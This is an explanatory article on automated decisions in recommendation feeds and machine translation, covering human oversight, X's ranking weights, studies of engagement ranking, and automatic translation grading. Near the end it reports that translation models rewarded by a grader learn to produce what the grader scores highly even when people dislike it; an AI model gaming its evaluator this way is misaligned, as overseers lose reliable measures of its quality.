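# Automated decisions at scale in recommendation, translation and driving: human oversight and the demand for explanation

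## What does it mean for machines to decide without anyone looking?

An automated decision is a choice that software makes and carries out without a person approving it first. Recommendation engines, machine translation and driverless cars make far more of these decisions than people could inspect. On an ordinary morning, a woman in Phoenix might open a video app and see clips that a program put in order, without anyone at the company seeing her feed first. She might then read a review of a Lisbon hotel that a model translated from Portuguese and no human translator read. On her way to work, her driverless taxi might wait for a gap in the traffic and turn left without anyone approving the turn.

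People still shaped all three systems. Engineers chose the objective, which is the quantity a system is trained or set to maximise. They also picked the data, ran tests and decided when the product was good enough to release. But they did not review the system's individual decisions about which clip to recommend, how to translate a sentence or when to turn.

### Where the boundary lies

An automated decision need not involve artificial intelligence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how European Union institutions handle personal data, counts both systems that follow fixed rules and systems that learn from data as automated decision-making. A program that rejects every form with a missing signature makes automated decisions, and so does a neural network that ranks videos.

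It is harder to tell whether a decision is automated when a person is involved. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use a tool called HART, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool's rating. The EDPS argues that a process is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". Frequent agreement is weak evidence of it, since officers would also agree with a rating that was right. The failure to look for is over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong output that a person could have caught.

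The strictest form of automated decision is machine-to-machine, in which the output goes straight to another program or device that acts on it. When the taxi turns left, planning software picks a path and passes it to the software that controls the steering and brakes. Share-trading programs that generate orders and submit them to the market work the same way. The feed and the translated review are looser cases because they end with a reader, who can provide a weak check by scrolling past a dull clip or doubting an odd sentence. If a rating program instead reads the translated review and adjusts the hotel's score, nobody is there to notice a mistake. Any safeguard then has to be built into the system or applied before or after the decision.

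### Where people can oversee a system

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets people notice, correct or stop what an automated system does. It can take three forms, which specialists usually describe by a person's position relative to a "loop" of machine decisions.

Review before action puts a person in the loop to approve each decision before it takes effect, as a translator would by checking every translated review before the hotel site posts it. Strictly, a decision that waits for approval is no longer automated, so a firm that chooses this safeguard gives up some of the automation. *Human Agency and Oversight* quotes the European Commission's expert group on AI as saying that human intervention in every decision cycle "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable".

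In live monitoring, a person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in, as a safety driver does in a test car. Aggregate oversight puts the person over the loop, where they inspect the system's objective, test results, error rates and samples of its output. For example, a manager might learn that 2% of last week's translations reversed the meaning of a sentence and withdraw the model, without approving or stopping any single translation.

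Each form of human oversight has drawbacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that over-the-loop review can handle large numbers of decisions but detects harm to individuals late. Live monitoring needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones, and review after the fact needs a record of what the system did. The book recommends layering all three forms of oversight according to the stakes, with individual approval kept for decisions above a certain value or those that affect vulnerable people.

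Writers disagree about which of these arrangements count as oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes people by their causal role. A person in the loop is constitutive, because the process yields no output without her, while a person on the loop is corrective, because she stands outside the normal chain but can prevent or override its output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) is stricter, reserving the term "overseer" for someone who is both prepared and in a position to monitor and intervene in order to reduce risk substantially. On this account, a clerk who must click "approve" on every case and does so without thinking is not an overseer, even though the process depends on her.

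The broad definition is more useful for comparing a feed, a translator and a taxi because it leaves open whether a given arrangement works, though the narrow one is a good reminder that having a person present guarantees very little. The EDPS has used both a narrow and a broad scope. Its 2025 paper focuses on real-time supervision, when an operator can still act before an output takes effect, whereas its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers measures "during and after" a system's operation, including audits of its logs. In the checklist, the EDPS also warns against using people to compensate for a poor system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS would keep it out of service until its makers have fixed it.

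### Explaining a decision and explaining a system

Oversight concerns what people can do about a system, while explanation concerns what they can know about it. People may want an explanation of a single decision or of the whole system, and the two are easily confused. Explaining a decision means showing why the system produced a particular output for a particular input, while explaining a system means describing what it is built to achieve, what data it uses and how its makers tested it.

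Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, wrote for a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard. They compare the general kind of account to explaining gravity or how to bake a cake: it lays out the rules and mentions no particular falling object or cake. They keep the word "explanation" for the particular kind, and they ask that it let an observer work out how far a given input influenced the output. In practice it should answer at least one of these questions:

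- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

An explanation can correctly describe how a system works without showing why it made a particular decision, or the reverse. Suppose a video app ranks clips by how long it expects each viewer to watch. That explains much about the app, but not why a clip about knife sharpening came top for one viewer. She might learn that it did because she watched two cooking videos on Sunday, and still not know whether the app serves its viewers well overall.

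An explanation also has to be faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the output and doesn't just sound plausible. This is hard even for people. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite psychological research from 1977 on how inaccurately people explain their decisions afterwards.

Explanations also take time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague, in the same group's example, might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so the profession asks this of new graduates and not of experienced doctors. The group concludes from such cases that society usually expects an explanation when three conditions are met. The decision must have affected someone other than the decision-maker, knowing that it was wrong must be useful, and there must be some reason to suspect an error. A car suddenly veering off an empty road would meet the third condition, while a smooth left turn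 would not.

The third condition fits human decisions better than unseen automated ones, because people have to notice something before they can suspect an error. The woman in Phoenix cannot suspect that the program was wrong to leave a clip out of her feed if she never learns the clip exists, and she will not spot a fluent mistranslation if she reads no Portuguese.

### The arithmetic of attention

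To estimate how many automated decisions people could review, suppose a service makes one billion a day and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each one she checks. In an eight-hour day, or 28,800 seconds, she can check 2,880 decisions. The one billion and the ten seconds are round assumptions, chosen to show the scale.

| What reviewers check | Decisions a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision, by two people separately | 1,000,000,000 | about 694,000 |
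| Every decision, once | 1,000,000,000 | about 347,000 |
| A 10% sample | 100,000,000 | about 34,700 |
| A 1% sample | 10,000,000 | about 3,470 |
| A fixed sample of 10,000 | 10,000 | 4 |

Two of these rows follow practices in the EDPS's 2026 checklist, which suggests that more than one person check high-stakes decisions independently and gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs. The EDPS wrote the checklist for public institutions, where one official may be able to review a tenth of the decisions. For a system that makes a billion decisions a day, a tenth is 100 million, and reviewing them would take as many people as live in a town.

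The table also overestimates how much reviewers can check. It assumes they take no breaks, while the checklist calls for workload quotas, realistic review times and cool-down periods after demanding cases. Ten seconds is enough to glance at a video's title, but comparing a translated paragraph with its original takes longer. At one minute per paragraph, a reviewer can check 480 a day, and the full check needs more than two million people. Adding reviewers would not help with the taxi, because the gap in the traffic would close before a reviewer had spent ten seconds on the left turn.

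Reviewing a random sample, as in the bottom row, can measure a common fault with little work. If 1% of all decisions are wrong, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 errors, and the reviewers can put the error rate at 1%, give or take 0.2 of a percentage point. That precision hardly depends on whether the service makes a million decisions a day or a billion. But at a billion a day, the four reviewers would leave about ten million other errors uncorrected, so sampling does almost nothing for the person affected by a particular mistake. It is also unlikely to catch rare faults. At that volume, an error that occurs once in a million decisions will happen about a thousand times a day, and the chance that a day's sample contains even one is about 1%.

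### Attention as the thing saved

The idea that people gain by not looking is older than the computer. The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead applied it to notation in his 1911 *Introduction to Mathematics*. He wrote that even dividing whole numbers took the highest mathematical ability before Arabic numerals reached Europe, and that whole populations learned it at school afterwards. Good symbols let the eye do what would otherwise take hard thought. He held that civilization advances by "extending the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking ...", and he rejected the copy-book maxim that people should always think about what they are doing. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are few, need fresh horses and belong only at decisive moments.

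*A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"* (2024) reads that sentence as a forecast of automation, but the sentence applies to automation only in part. Whitehead's schoolchild does the division herself and can recheck her steps if the answer looks odd, whereas the taxi's passenger performs no operation and so has no steps to check.

Herbert Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) opens with a comparison, reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2015). His neighbours had bought a male and a female rabbit, and a world rich in rabbits is soon poor in lettuce. Information similarly uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost therefore falls on the recipient, and Simon told his friends to include their reading time when working out what their newspaper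 cost them.

From this Simon drew a design rule, which the management essay *Information and Attention* quotes in full. A computer or a new department lightens the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it puts out. Simon thought designers should begin with how much information a system can safely keep from people, rather than with what it will supply, as they usually do. He described a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever there was a lot of news. The ministry bought faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the minister and his staff could read that much.

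*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) collects extracts from Simon's fellow panellists, who took different views. The economist Martin Shubik observed that full, detailed accounts do not protect the average shareholder, and that a swindler can use footnotes to confuse the unwary. The political scientist Karl Deutsch was more wary of discarding information. He described attention as a series of operations in which a person recognises what matters, keeps track of it, interprets it, chooses a response, carries it out and learns from the result. The reviewer with ten seconds has time for perhaps the first of these. Deutsch added that this work depends on memory, and that organisations need some redundancy so that a single bottleneck does not cause them to lose something important. His point applies to automated decisions, because investigators will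 want the full log of the taxi's left turn if the car hits a cyclist, even though the log is of no use to anyone when the turn goes well.

Some people argue that requiring an explanation for each automated decision would defeat the purpose of automation by giving people back the work it had relieved them of. Others reply that people can safely stop watching only if someone can find out why the system made a decision that went wrong.

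## How does a recommendation engine choose, and what do people control?

A recommendation engine picks a short list of items for one person from a stock too large to browse. Video apps, online shops and music services use these engines, and most keep the details private. X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Outsiders can therefore follow a request through X's "For You" feed, the ranked stream of posts that users see by default.

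### From 400 million posts to 35

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that X's users write about 400 million posts a day and that each user reads only a few hundred of them. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* reprints the company's own 2023 figure of roughly 500 million posts a day.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's guide to the code X released in August 2026, describes what happens when someone opens the feed. The blogger used AI to help read the code, so some details could be wrong, but the outline matches the description X (2026) published with an earlier version of the code in May.

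Suppose the woman in Phoenix opens X instead of her video app. The system begins with retrieval, gathering a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts by accounts she follows. Others come from strangers, and a model finds them by turning her history and each post into lists of numbers and picking posts whose numbers closely match hers. Retrieval is quick and rough because predicting carefully how she would respond to every post on the platform would take far too much computing.

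A ranking model then evaluates each candidate post separately, making about sixty predictions. These include the chance that she will like, reply to or repost the post, the chance that she will follow, mute or report its author, and how many seconds she will spend looking at it. A formula combines the predictions into one score, which a few fixed rules adjust. The system selects the top 50 posts, drops any that fail its visibility checks and shows her 35. Selecting 15 extra lets it replace dropped posts. It inserts ads last and may reorder posts so that each ad sits beside suitable ones. If she refreshes within three minutes, the system can reuse the existing scores.

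X then records that she liked one post, replied to another and scrolled past the rest, and such records become training data for later predictions. This data is easy to collect because nobody has to judge the posts, but it doesn't show how she would have responded to posts X never showed her. X reduces this gap slightly with a rule that can lift one little-seen post, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in the feed.

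### How predictions become a score

Engineers give each action a weight, which sets how much that action counts. The score of a post for a particular viewer is then:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability) over all actions

The *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists Twitter's March 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives a weight of −369 for a report, in which a user flags a post as breaking the rules. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that the woman will like post A, a 1% chance that she will reply and a 0.01% chance that she will report it. Multiplying each chance by its weight gives 0.05, 0.135 and −0.037, which add up to a score of 0.148. Post B is twice as likely to get a like, a tenth as likely to get a reply and equally likely to be reported. It scores 0.077,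 so post A appears higher in her feed.

By August 2026, the weight of a like was still 0.5, but X had cut the weight of a reply to 5 and that of a report to −234. With the same predictions, post B now narrowly ranks first.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a report | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.148 | 0.077 |
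| Score with the August 2026 weights | 0.077 | 0.082 |

The real formula had 15 terms in 2023 and has about sixty now, so these scores only illustrate how the weights work. But someone changed the order of the two posts just by editing two numbers in a settings file, since the woman's tastes and the posts themselves are the same in both rows.

As JOPR explains, the formula multiplies the report weight by the predicted chance that this viewer will report the post, and it doesn't count the reports or likes the post already has. The weight is very large because reports are so rare that their predicted probability would otherwise hardly affect the score. People often misread the weights, and a claim went around that one report cancels 468 likes, based on dividing the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5.

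The score also rises by the same amount whether the likely reply is friendly or angry.

### The advertising auction

An advertiser's bid for ad space comes from a similar calculation with a single term, measured in money. Suppose the woman taps a link in her feed to a news site. While the page loads, the site's software offers an empty ad space to an exchange, a program that runs auctions. The exchange sends a description of the page and the viewer to many bidding programs that act for advertisers.

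One bidding program acts for a shoe shop that earns $40 per sale. The program predicts a one in 5,000 chance that showing a visitor an ad will lead her to buy, so the ad space is worth 0.8 cents to the shop, and the program bids up to that amount. The exchange sells the space to the highest bidder, whose ad then appears. The auction takes about a tenth of a second.

This decision happens more purely between machines than any in the feed, because programs make the offer, place the bids and complete the sale. The woman sees the winning ad but not the price, the losing bids or the prediction about her. Nobody at the shop or the news site sees them during the sale either.

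People do their work before and after the auction. The shop's staff set a budget, a maximum bid, an audience and a list of sites to avoid, while the news site sets a minimum price and bans some kinds of ads. The exchange's owners decide whether the winner pays its own bid or the runner-up's. Afterwards everyone reads totals of money spent, clicks and sales. The shop can see from those totals that a campaign lost money, but probably not that one of its ads ran beside a report of a shoe factory fire.

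### What engineers decide

The most important choice a social network's staff make is what its recommendation engine should optimize for. Most large networks choose engagement, meaning user actions that a computer can count, such as liking, replying or watching to the end. Ziv Epstein, a researcher who studies X's feed, says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure.

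The weights turn that general aim into a ranking, and X's staff change them. For example, X raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutual followers, people who follow each other. If the woman and post A's author follow each other, this change raises post A's score from 0.077 to 0.227 and puts it well ahead of post B again. A mutual follower's post gains very little if she is unlikely to reply to it.

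JOPR also found a number of rules that people wrote by hand and that act after the model has made its predictions:

- Posts by strangers keep only 75% of their score, and so do replies and reposts by people the viewer follows.
- If one author has several posts among the candidates, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%.
- A setting, currently 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, balances high scores against variety.
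- Posts by strangers face 26 visibility checks that posts by followed accounts do not.
- A filter removes certain posts from recommendations because of Brazilian election law.

A single rule can matter as much as the weights. If post B came from a stranger and post A was an original post by someone the woman follows, the 75% rule would cut post B's score from 0.082 to 0.061, and post A would lead even without the bonus for mutual followers. A filter that catches nearly all spam also catches some innocent posts. With its extra visibility checks, X accepts this mistake when it recommends strangers, but not when it might hide someone the user chose to follow, which it considers worse.

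Engineers usually decide whether to keep a change by running an A/B test. They show the old ranking to one random group of users and the new ranking to another, then compare the totals. No one needs to read either group's feeds. But the test can only favour what the engineers decided to measure. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites internal tests at Twitter in which ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did. Those tests could not establish whether people were glad they had spent that time there.

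### What outsiders can read in the code

Twitter first published its recommendation code in 2023 but withheld the training data and trained models. That system had many separate parts and hundreds of features, which are signals that engineers choose by hand for a model to use. On 20 January 2026 X published a replacement built around a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that it had adapted from xAI's Grok-1 language model. Hello AI quotes X's announcement that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (rules of thumb). The new model itself determines which parts of a user's history matter.

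Ten days earlier, Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised to publish the code again every four weeks with notes on what had changed (PPC Land, 2026). Researchers were unimpressed by the January release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that it was a "redacted" version that gave a pretence of transparency. Experts cited in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* thought the code revealed little because the data behind the AI model was unclear. The Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the 2023 release supports them, arguing that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets, because the data contains the behaviour patterns the system uses.

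X has since addressed some of the criticism. In May it added software that lets outsiders run retrieval and ranking from start to finish. The August release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights and filters, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Users who post at least ten times a month can also download a file listing any labels X has put on their account or posts. Social Media Today quotes the company as hoping that people will learn "why they see particular content". An author can learn from the labels why few people saw a post, but they would not help the woman in Phoenix find out why post A came above post B. Publishing the code also does not prove that X's servers run the same version.

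The hand-written rules in the August code are largely compatible with the January announcement, because engineers gave up choosing what goes into the model but kept control of what happens to its predictions. An engineer can still look up post A, see a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and work out the score by hand. Finding out why the model predicted 10% is much harder than it was when people chose the inputs.

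Other companies have gone further with generative recommenders, which choose the next item much as a language model chooses the next word. Meta's HSTU processes a user's past actions as one long sequence instead of using many hand-built features. OneRec, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, also merges retrieval and ranking into a single model that generates the list of videos directly. People at Kuaishou still decide what to reward in training, but a person who wants to know why a video appeared no longer has a list of candidates or a separate score for each stage to check.

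### What engagement ranking selects

In February 2023, before Twitter became X, Milli and colleagues tested which tweets its ranking chose for people. *PNAS Nexus* published the final version of the study in 2025. The team recruited 806 users in the United States and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each of them. For comparison, the team also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in a single random order.

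Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). Among political tweets the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each, and they left readers feeling slightly worse about those opponents. Overall, participants wanted to see tweets like the ranked ones a little more than the chronological ones, by 0.06, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18.

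This is good evidence that the ranking added anger beyond what people would have seen just from the accounts they chose to follow. But it covers only a few moments in one month, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also cannot show whether the feed changed what anyone believed.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned active X users in the United States to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people answered questions about politics. Some had used the ranked feed before the experiment and others the chronological one, so the team could measure the effects of both turning the ranking on and turning it off.

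Turning on the algorithmic feed made people use X more and moved some of their opinions to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Across all questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 of a standard deviation. Party loyalty and hostility between supporters of different parties did not change measurably.

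Turning the ranking off had no comparable effect. The group whose ranking was turned off was about three times as large as the other, so a shortage of participants is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers point to the accounts people follow. In the ranked feed, posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often than in the chronological feed, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. People new to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feed. The two groups may also have differed in ways the survey missed, because the people who started on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it.

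The same explanation might account for an earlier result from Facebook and Instagram. In 2020, researchers working with Meta, which owns both, switched users to a chronological feed and found no effect on their political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that most of the effect has already happened by the time such tests begin. Their own figures come from one platform in one summer, and X has since replaced its ranking system.

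Replies seem to be part of the reason these feeds show users so much they dislike. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values in September and October 2024 and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts from both of their feeds. The ranking was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to things they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the ranking seemed to respond to them strongly, as 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that replies caused the pattern, but the explanation is plausible because the 2023 weights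 counted a likely reply 27 times as heavily as a likely like.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely agreed with this account of the past. He wrote that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, and that a "15x boost" for friends' posts had since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The boost matches the bonus for mutual followers in the August code, but that bonus raises a weight from 5 to 20, which multiplies it by four, not 15. 404 Media gives no measurements to support the claimed reduction, so outsiders have little reason yet to accept its size.

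Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared three feeds over two months and about 20 million posts. One ranked posts by engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third lowered toxic posts and posts from people who post very heavily, and raised posts likely to start a constructive discussion. The researchers found that diversifying the feed in this way reduced users' exposure to toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment.

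### Do user controls work?

Users have some controls, such as buttons to reject a post or block an account, but these have a poor record. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, studied YouTube with volunteers who used a browser extension. Even the most effective of YouTube's controls prevented fewer than half of unwanted recommendations, and "dislike" and "not interested" prevented far fewer. YouTube may have improved since then, but the X code shows one reason why such buttons can have little effect. A click on "not interested" is only one signal among many, so similar posts can still score well if the model predicts that the user will reply to them.

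Switching to the chronological feed is simpler because it turns the ranking off. Of the users Gauthier and colleagues recruited, 24% had already done so. But their experiment suggests that a user who switches after years of ranked posts keeps much of the ranking's influence, because she still follows the accounts she added during those years. To remove that influence, she would also have to unfollow some of them.

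Another option is to rank by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had rated. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan than those Twitter's own ranking chose. However, most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the team broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, hostile tweets became much less common, and people did not see more tweets from their own side. The simulation may exaggerate the problem because it had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a full platform would have more civil posts by opponents to offer.

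In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), participants chose how much they wanted to see of values such as tolerance or achievement, and software re-ranked their own X feeds to match. Each person then saw the new feed beside the original without being told which was which. People could tell them apart, though less reliably when they had combined many values. A visible effect is the minimum a control needs to be useful, but it doesn't establish that people would be happier with the new feed after a month.

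It also differs from the buttons because it acts on the whole feed at once. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) weighed the balance of views across a news feed instead of judging one post at a time. They also had to trade off values, for example when a trustworthy story was less relevant. A user who sets such preferences does for her own feed what X's engineers do for everyone's, and like them she will mostly judge the result without seeing the posts that were left out.

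## How does machine translation reach readers without a human check?

A woman in Phoenix reading a translated review of a Lisbon hotel cannot check it against the Portuguese, so she depends on how the translation was made and whether anyone checked it before it reached her.

### How a model writes a translation

Translation models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent its tokens and how they relate to each other. It then writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source and on what it has written so far. The software picks a token, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the model signals the end. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

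P(translation | source) = P(token 1 | source) × P(token 2 | source, token 1) × P(token 3 | source, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a hotel guest wrote "O pequeno-almoço era esquisito", which is Portuguese for "The breakfast was strange". The Spanish word "exquisito" looks almost the same but means "delicious". A model that has mixed up the two languages might write "The breakfast was", then give "exquisite" a probability of 50% and "strange" 45%, and pick "exquisite". The result is a normal English sentence that a guest could easily have written, and the site doesn't show that "strange" was almost as likely.

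No step in this procedure checks the finished sentence against the breakfast it describes. The model has learned from huge amounts of ordinary text which words tend to follow which, so its mistakes usually read like ordinary text. Omissions are especially hard to notice because a missing sentence leaves no gap on the page.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper by Tencent's translation team, reports at least one accuracy problem in 56% of 5,000 translations of real-world texts by the team's previous model. About 21% of the translations left something out or added something. The team says its new model produces 74% fewer translations with omissions or additions, which would reduce that share to about 5.5%. But these counts come from an automatic judge that Tencent built itself, and the 56% probably includes many slips that a reader could tolerate.

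### Three routes to a reader

Machine translation reaches readers fastest when a company publishes or uses it raw, meaning without human correction. Raw machine translation suits product listings, customer reviews, help pages and support chats, where there is a lot of text and each piece has little value. People oversee only its overall quality, by testing samples.

Automatic video dubbing also delivers machine translation without a human check, but in more steps. One program transcribes the speech, another translates the transcript and a third reads the translation aloud. If the first program gets a word wrong, nothing in the transcript marks the error for the second.

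In post-editing, a human translator corrects the machine's draft before anyone uses it. A US health rule requires this for critical texts. Post-editing costs far more than raw machine output, and post-editors miss some errors.

Software can also correct translations. AIDA Agents, a platform described in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the European Association for Machine Translation, uses language models to translate a text, rate the result, edit it and rate it again. Its developers say 70–98% of segments in an industrial test were ready to publish without human editing. A segment is the text a translation system handles at one time, usually a sentence or a paragraph.

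Independent tests are less encouraging. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs yearly contests on shared data. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on six programs built to correct machine translations into six languages. Two raised the average quality score and four lowered it. Most also failed to improve translations of automatically transcribed speech, which is a bad sign for dubbing. A model produced the quality score, so the contest doesn't establish which translations human readers would have preferred.

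The remaining route uses a quality-estimation model, which predicts how good each translation is without a human translation to compare it with. Segments that score above a cut-off are published directly, and a person reads the rest. The decision about which translations go unchecked is therefore also automated.

WMT26 (2026) added a contest in which programs try to find segments that can be "published or consumed without further human intervention". A segment qualifies only if a human rater gave it at least 85 points out of 100 and marked no errors, including errors of style. A paper at the *Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation* (2026) instead calls a translation publishable if it has no major or critical errors, and combines the assessments of several language models to decide. A translation whose only flaw is a clumsy phrase would meet the second definition but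 not the first. A company therefore has to decide which errors it is willing to publish before it can judge how well its automatic check works.

### How a model learns to grade translations

Quality estimation starts with people marking errors. In the method WMT uses most, a rater highlights each error, labels it minor or major, and then sets a slider between 0 and 100%. The instructions describe 0% as broken, 33% as flawed, 66% as good and 100% as perfect. A more detailed method also records each error's type and calculates the score, usually by subtracting one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

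Lavie and colleagues illustrate the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" They give the translation a score of 25%. The English is perfect, so a grader that saw only the translation would have no reason to mark it down.

Rating machine translations takes a lot of human work. According to *In the Blind* (2026), raters for the main WMT 2026 translation contest marked 561,481 errors in 102,060 items from 48 systems, and called about half of them major.

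To train a grader, engineers give a model a source text and its translation and have it predict the human score. They adjust the model slightly to reduce the difference between the predicted and human scores, and repeat this over many rated examples. Engineers trained CometKiwi, a widely used grader from 2022, this way on several years of WMT ratings. It can then score a new translation with no person involved.

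Many newer graders are general language models that engineers instruct to judge translations. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, built one for the error-free contest by trying different instructions on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They chose to prompt the model for a score without asking it to find specific errors or justify its answer. This keeps the gate's computing needs low, but a reviewer who receives a low-scoring segment isn't told what is wrong with it.

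Garland and Berger also had to pick a cut-off without knowing how strict the 2026 human raters would be. Some designs worked very well at one cut-off and much worse on either side. They preferred a design that performed slightly less well at its best cut-off but worked well over a wider range. A company faces the same problem when it starts to translate a new kind of text, although it can have people rate some of that text first.

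### How well the grades match human judgement

The WMT 2025 contest tested graders on 16 language pairs. For single segments, it counted how often a grader ranked two translations of the same text as a human rater did, with ties allowed. About 19% of the translation pairs were ties, so picking the better translation at random and never predicting a tie would be right about 40% of the time.

Microsoft's GEMBA-v2 was the best of the graders that worked without a human reference translation. It was right 53% of the time on the 14 language pairs that had references, compared with 48% for CometKiwi. The organisers also included a control model that was given only the translation, and it scored 49%. A grader that also uses the source text should easily beat that control. CometKiwi did not, which suggests that it relied heavily on how good the translation looked, and that doesn't help catch a fluent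 mistake like "exquisite".

Grading translations by a translation model's own probabilities worked no better. One entry used the average probability that the model assigned to each translation's tokens, after the entry's makers had tuned the model to make those probabilities track quality. That entry scored 46%.

Language models were much better at comparing whole translation systems than single segments. GPT-4.1 scored 0.85 on a measure of how well it compared systems, where 1 means full agreement with human raters, but it was right on only 49% of the comparisons between single segments. Its random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of segments, so it can help a company choose between two translation systems. A gate gets no such benefit because it has to assess each segment separately.

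Graders were even worse at locating errors. The best system found about 11% of the faulty text, and about 28% of what it highlighted was faulty. Its combined score was 13.5%, compared with 47.5% for a second human rater. People also disagreed a lot. On English-to-Japanese translations, the second rater scored only 12%.

When an automatic grader decides which translations can skip a human check, the most relevant test may be whether it catches disastrous ones. Lavie and colleagues looked at translations that a first rater had scored below 10 out of 100. The table shows how well a second rater and the automatic graders identified them. Each score combines the share of these translations that were flagged with the share of flags that were correct.

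| From English into | Second human rater | Best automatic grader | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 84% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% | 58% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 41% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% | 14% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 13% |

Many of the disasters in the first three languages were translations into the wrong dialect, script or language. Some Serbian translations, for example, used the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic. A Serbian reader would see this at once, but the graders often missed it. The organisers chose each grader's cut-off after seeing the answers, so a gate in real use could do worse. But they also picked texts that are hard to translate, so a gate for easier texts such as short hotel reviews might do better.

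Graders also lose accuracy when developers use them to train translators. If a developer rewards a translator for high grades, it learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, including translations that people dislike. When the organisers removed translators that might have had such training, an older grader called COMET's agreement with people about which systems were best rose from 0.71 to 0.77. A company that builds a gate would therefore do well to use a grader that wasn't used to train its translator.

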